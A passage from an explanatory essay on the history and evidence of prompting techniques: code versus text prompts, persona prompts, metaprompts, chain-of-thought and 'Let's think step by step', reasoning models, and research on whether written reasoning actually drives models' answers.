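| Putting two steps in order | 49.5 / 53.2 | 62.2 / 72.7 | 68.8 / 76.1 |
| Matching a step to a goal | 34.7 / 30.2 | 92.4 / 89.8 | 91.9 / 91.5 |
| Resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) | 51.3 / 50.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 | 62.8 / 72.6 |
| Classifying film reviews (IMDb) | 87.2 / 93.5 | 94.5 / 95.1 | 94.0 / 95.2 |
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | not tested | 47.0 / 44.9 | 49.0 / 35.0 |

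Code prompts did better than text prompts on three of the 12 tasks with code-davinci-002 and on five with text-davinci-002. Zhang and colleagues found no simple way to predict which tasks would benefit. The tasks in the first two rows use the same source material, yet code helped with one and hurt the other. Changing the style of the code shifted accuracy by almost 14 points on two tasks. They filled each prompt with examples, up to 4,000 tokens in total, so the study provides little evidence about how code and text compare without examples.

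### Prompts for models trained to follow instructions

Training a model to follow instructions removes much of the problem in the French example. A chat assistant normally treats "Translate French to English" as a request, so the user no longer has to write the request as the start of a document. Other parts of the older advice remain in use. The developers in Liang and colleagues' study spelled out their assumptions and used layout, including numbered lists and labelled data formats. Nine put examples in their prompts, while three avoided them because they thought the output became too much like the examples.

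Prompts also still use proxies. One developer asked for code explanations that a sixth grader could understand. The explanations were too long, so the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations got shorter.

The most common proxy today is the persona prompt, such as "You are an expert in biology". Whether it makes answers more accurate is disputed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Both effects were larger in models with more training to follow system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

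Hu and colleagues conclude that personas strengthen what a model learns from instruction training, such as format and tone, but interfere with recalling facts. Their results on open-ended questions fit this conclusion less well. Expert personas lowered coding scores by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale but raised science and engineering scores by 0.60, although both categories depend on knowledge.

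Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found more favorable results in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine instruction-trained models on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Their personas were mostly one line long, which may explain part of the disagreement, but even the shortest persona in Hu and colleagues' study lowered MMLU scores. Neither study supports adding an expert persona as a general way to improve factual accuracy.

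For open-ended questions, personas seem mainly to change the style of the answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions and another model score the answers out of five. Their best method of choosing an expert raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall average hardly changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Personas did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. This is roughly what Reynolds and McDonell's idea of a proxy would predict, because a proxy conveys how to answer but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

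Irrelevant details in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models personas with only a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They looked at the most harmful persona for each task, so the typical effect is smaller. But all nine models were affected on some tasks, and instructions meant to prevent the problem helped only the largest ones. For a base model, a favourite colour is a clue to what kind of document the prompt belongs to and how it will continue. Instruction-trained models evidently still use such clues.

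## Can a prompt make a model reason in steps or write its own instructions?

GPT-3 gets some questions wrong even when the prompt makes the task clear. Reynolds and McDonell point out that it barely beat random guessing on parts of one multiple-choice test, although its longer writing suggested wide knowledge. They suspect the format was part of the cause, because GPT-3 had to answer in its first token.

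### Written steps as working memory

GPT-3 produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass can perform only so many operations in sequence, however hard the question. If the model immediately answers with a single letter, all the reasoning has to fit into the pass that produces it. If it writes something else first, each new token brings another pass, which can use the text already written. That text serves as working memory, like scratch paper for a person taking a test.

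Reynolds and McDonell use the term "serializing reasoning" for getting a model to reason in steps, and they list several ways to do it: working through a procedure step by step, criticizing a proposed answer, or elaborating on the question until the right answer comes up by association. The methods essay on generative.ink adds that each step must be easier than the whole problem. For example, GPT-3 had memorized single-digit arithmetic but not five-digit arithmetic, and checking a square root is easier than finding one.

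Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) gives a toy model of why this matters so much. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer, it solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. On a five-step problem, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds 3% of the time, which rises to 59% at 90% per step and 95% at 99%. A weak model would therefore probably gain little from writing its steps out.

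Branwen also suggests that a base model doesn't reason in steps unprompted because people rarely show their work in the text it learned from. The likely continuation of a question is therefore an immediate answer, even when the model can't compute that answer in one pass.

### The verdict has to come last

If the model answers before it explains, the explanation can't improve the answer. The model will probably also defend its answer, as people usually do after giving one. Reynolds and McDonell call this rationalizing, after an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They recommend a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices", which makes an immediate answer a less natural continuation.

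The blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* applies the same order to few-shot prompts. In one test, GPT-3 had to judge whether a legal compliance tool would be a good product to sell to startups. When the prompt's four examples gave only verdicts, GPT-3 assigned 53% probability to yes and 42% to no. When each example had a line of reasoning before its verdict, GPT-3 wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and the probability of no rose to 88%.

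The author thought "no" was correct, which is a matter of opinion. A bigger problem is that one of the added lines already explained that startups are usually too small to have an in-house legal team, so GPT-3 may just have paraphrased that line. The post's only other test, on whether some dogs are smaller than cats, doesn't have this flaw, and the answer also changed from wrong to right.

### Getting the answer back out

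Once the model can write freely, a program scoring its answers has to find out when the reasoning is over and what the verdict is. Reynolds and McDonell's solution is to insert the words "Thus, the correct answer is" and let the model finish the sentence. To decide where to insert them, they measure after each token t how likely the phrase would be at that point:

S(t) = log P("Thus, the correct answer is" | question, reasoning up to token t)

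They insert the phrase where S(t) is highest, assuming that it fits best when the reasoning has just finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase has a probability of 0.001 after the first sentence of reasoning, 0.02 after the second, 0.15 after the third and 0.03 after the fourth. The phrase belongs after the third sentence, but the probability doesn't drop until after the fourth. The program therefore has to write past the peak, delete the extra text and insert the phrase there.

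Reynolds and McDonell don't say how far to continue past a peak before treating it as final. Stopping at the first small dip could cut the reasoning short, while waiting longer uses more computation. The method also measures only whether a conclusion would sound natural at that point, so a confident but wrong argument can also produce a clear peak.

### Metaprompts

A phrase written for one kind of problem takes human effort, and it may be useless for the next kind. Metaprompts are meant to avoid this by leaving the specific prompt to the model. (Branwen uses the word more narrowly, for prompts that explicitly describe the job of writing prompts.)

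Openings such as "This problem asks us to" and "For a problem like this," are the shortest metaprompts. A plausible continuation has to restate the problem or describe a method, and that text then guides what the model writes next. Reynolds and McDonell think GPT-3 has already learned many such methods, so the opening only has to get the model to use one. This is an example of task location in which the task is reasoning.

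Other metaprompts are templates that alternate fixed text with blanks for the model to fill. One for multiple-choice questions has the text "we will analyze each of the options and determine", followed by a blank, then "Let's begin" and another blank. Shorter blanks give the model fewer chances to go off task.

The Expert Generator is a story template in which the narrator enters a question into a machine that simulates whoever is best qualified to answer it. GPT-3 completes a sentence about the kind of expert required, then supplies the name on the machine's screen. The narrator puts the question to this person, so GPT-3 itself selects the memetic proxy. When the question was how to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, the machine produced Elon Musk, which surprised the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. "Prompt Programming for Large Language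 Models" ends the example there, but in the methods essay a simulated Musk goes on to recommend that all of humankind upload its consciousness into a global AI.

### What GPT-3 did with the metaprompts

The paper's simplest example defines f(x) = x*x and asks for f(f(3)). Since f(3) is 9, the answer is f(9) = 81. After the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27. It replaced the inner f(3) correctly, but then multiplied by another 3 instead of squaring the 9. On the next line it stated that f(3) is 9 and again concluded that f(f(3)) is 27. This looks like the rationalization that Reynolds and McDonell warn about, because GPT-3 had already written 27 before it stated the correct intermediate step.

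"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" prints the output without mentioning that it is wrong. The algebra corrected in the methods essay in November 2021 is a similar case. Given "To solve this problem," GPT-3 correctly reduced f(f(x)) to f(x)*f(x), then turned that into x*x*x and again got 27. With the Expert Generator, GPT-3 named John von Neumann as the expert and wrote that he stared silently at the narrator each time the question came up.

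Another example is an analogy question from the SAT, the American college admissions test. It asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The answer is "fledgling" and "experience", because a braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience. When asked to split the problem into steps, GPT-3 wrote a sensible plan: identify the relationship in the original pair, do the same for each option, choose the closest match, and eliminate options if the answer was unclear.

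It then correctly stated that a braggart is the opposite of modest. But for each option it described both words as nouns and defined them, without naming the relationship between them. It correctly rejected three pairs because the words were not opposites. It then used the same sentence to reject "fledgling" and "experience", which it should have kept, and was left with "invalid" and "malady". The essay's author attributes the error to the repetition, which by then influenced the output more than the reasoning did. Putting each option in a separate prompt might help, because no pattern could build up.

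| Metaprompt | f(f(3)) | SAT analogy |
|---|---|---|
| "To solve this problem," | 27, wrong | Right |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 27, wrong | Wrong |
| Template for multiple-choice questions | Not shown | Wrong |
| Expert Generator | No answer | Not shown |

The one success in the table may be luck, since the author suspects it depended on the correct option coming first. The multiple-choice template failed in another way, with GPT-3 rejecting "fledgling" and "experience" because they were opposites. Outside the table, the Expert Generator produced a correct explanation, attributed to Carl Sagan, of why the sky is blue, bringing the total to two right answers out of seven.

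The paper's versions of the SAT examples stop before GPT-3 reaches an answer, so readers see a good plan but not its result. The examples show what metaprompts can elicit, but Reynolds and McDonell did not measure a success rate or compare metaprompts with asking the question alone. They did write that metaprompts would need testing on a range of tasks and models.

### The first large test

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues ran such a test with the phrase "Let's think step by step" on 12 sets of reasoning problems. Most of their results come from the instruction-trained text-davinci-002. They extracted the answer more simply than Reynolds and McDonell had. After the model finished its reasoning, the program added a line such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed.

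The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight examples with written steps, plus the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

The five words raised accuracy far more than eight ordinary examples did. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Small models gained little, as the toy model would predict.

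Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including the one from Reynolds and McDonell's paper. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%, fourth out of the 16 and 6.5 points below the best. Its improvement over the bare question was nearly nine-tenths of the best phrase's. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, so adding words alone didn't produce the gain. Kojima and colleagues used a newer model than Reynolds and McDonell did, so we can't infer from the 72.2% how often the phrase would have worked in 2021.

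Some of the gains did not come from reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the final line to "The answer is", the score was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The whole improvement had come from a poorly worded baseline, the same mistake Reynolds and McDonell had found in OpenAI's translation test. The arithmetic gain remained after the same change, with MultiArith scores of 22.7% without reasoning and 79.3% with it.

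On another set of everyday-knowledge questions, the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sometimes the model reasoned sensibly but didn't choose a single option. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

### Who had the idea first?

Reynolds and McDonell published almost a year before *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022), which gave the technique its usual name. The AI Dungeon dialogues of 2020, including Robertson's in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, came before both. Reynolds and McDonell also credit Branwen with expecting that problems too hard for one pass might be solvable in pieces. Branwen now makes the argument in full on his *GPT-3* page, where he calls some problems "too inherently serial" for a single step, but he has revised the page since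 2020.

The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2020 experiment in which Matt Brockman reached 69% on Word in Context, a benchmark for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored below chance on it in OpenAI's tests.

Reynolds and McDonell mainly made the technique more general. A person had steered GPT-3 through each problem in the earlier dialogues, and they proposed that one stock phrase could replace that person. They also combined the warning about premature verdicts with an automatic way to extract the answer. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge the phrase but say it was treated as specific to one task. That seems unfair, since Reynolds and McDonell's paper calls it "generic" and applies it to both algebra and word analogies. Kojima and colleagues also object that nobody had measured the phrase's effect, which is correct.

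Later researchers measured the effect. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues put worked reasoning into few-shot examples, which raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, and found that the benefit depended on model size. Branwen describes this academic work as rediscovery, which is fair for the trick itself, but nobody could have learned from the 2020 posts how much it helped, on which tasks, or for which models.

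### From a phrase to a trained habit

Developers have since built the technique into the models. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering, typically with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that such models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that in May 2026 one solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model found this proof by reasoning, without a proof checker.

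A model that already writes out its steps should gain little from being asked to. The last two rows of the arithmetic table are early evidence for this. When the examples contained written steps, adding "Let's think step by step" changed the scores by −0.2 and +2.8 points. The benefit also depends on the task. Among the later papers in Branwen's directory, Sprague and colleagues (2024) conclude that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that it can hurt on tasks where deliberation makes people do worse.

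Written steps still matter a great deal. According to the directory's entry for Woodruff and colleagues (2026), frontier models can solve three-minute problems half the time without any written reasoning. Such problems are much harder than f(f(3)) but far easier than an open problem in mathematics.

### Do the written steps cause the answer?

Reynolds and McDonell's argument assumes that the model uses what it writes. Much of the evidence Quanta Magazine collects suggests that it often doesn't, or not in the way a reader would expect. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace written reasoning. Others, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, found that 30% to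 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

A dot records no intermediate result, so it can't be working memory in Reynolds and McDonell's sense, but it does let the network do more computation. The dots therefore support the idea that a model needs more computation than an immediate answer allows, and count against the idea that it must put its reasoning into words. The Northeastern and Berkeley figures still leave 40% to 70% of steps with more than a minimal effect, so they weaken the argument less than they seem to.

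Kambhampati hypothesizes that the text makes a correct answer more likely to come next, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. He offers this as an alternative to the view that models reason in writing, but it closely resembles a procedure that Reynolds and McDonell list, which is to elaborate on a question until the answer comes up by association.

Bubeck rejects some of the sceptical research, saying that a well-known set of negative results from Apple reflected a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Outsiders can't easily check how far the other findings apply to the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. The mathematical results strongly suggest that at least some of the written reasoning is useful. But a correct proof can't show that the accompanying text accurately records how the model found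 it. Even when the verdict comes last, the reasoning may be a rationalization if the network had already determined its answer before writing it down.

### Prompts written by machines

Reynolds and McDonell thought the greatest limitation of prompt programming was its lack of automatic methods. Some existed in 2021, but they used separate models or adjusted the prompt mathematically, which can produce text no person would write. A metaprompt needs only the model and ordinary language.

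Automatic prompt optimization now means a more systematic process in which a model proposes many instructions for a task, and a program tests each on questions with known answers, then keeps the best or uses them as the basis for another round. Kojima and colleagues compared their 16 phrases by hand and left the automatic version as an open question. A metaprompt differs mainly in that it involves no scoring. It generates new instructions for every question with no way to check whether they are any good, as the SAT example shows.

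When many prompts are scored, the highest score is partly luck. Suppose 16 phrases would all get 70% right in the long run, and a program tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 78% on average, but its lead will disappear on new questions. A fair test therefore needs questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. "Let's think step by step" passes such a test, since it scored highest on MultiArith and also quadrupled the score on GSM8K.

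Reasoning models combine the paper's two ideas, reasoning in steps and having a model write its own instructions. Quanta Magazine describes their chains of thought as prompts that the models generate and feed back to themselves, which is close to what a metaprompt was supposed to elicit. The models are now trained to do this without an opening phrase from the user, and rewarding correct answers during training provides the testing that Reynolds and McDonell left to others.
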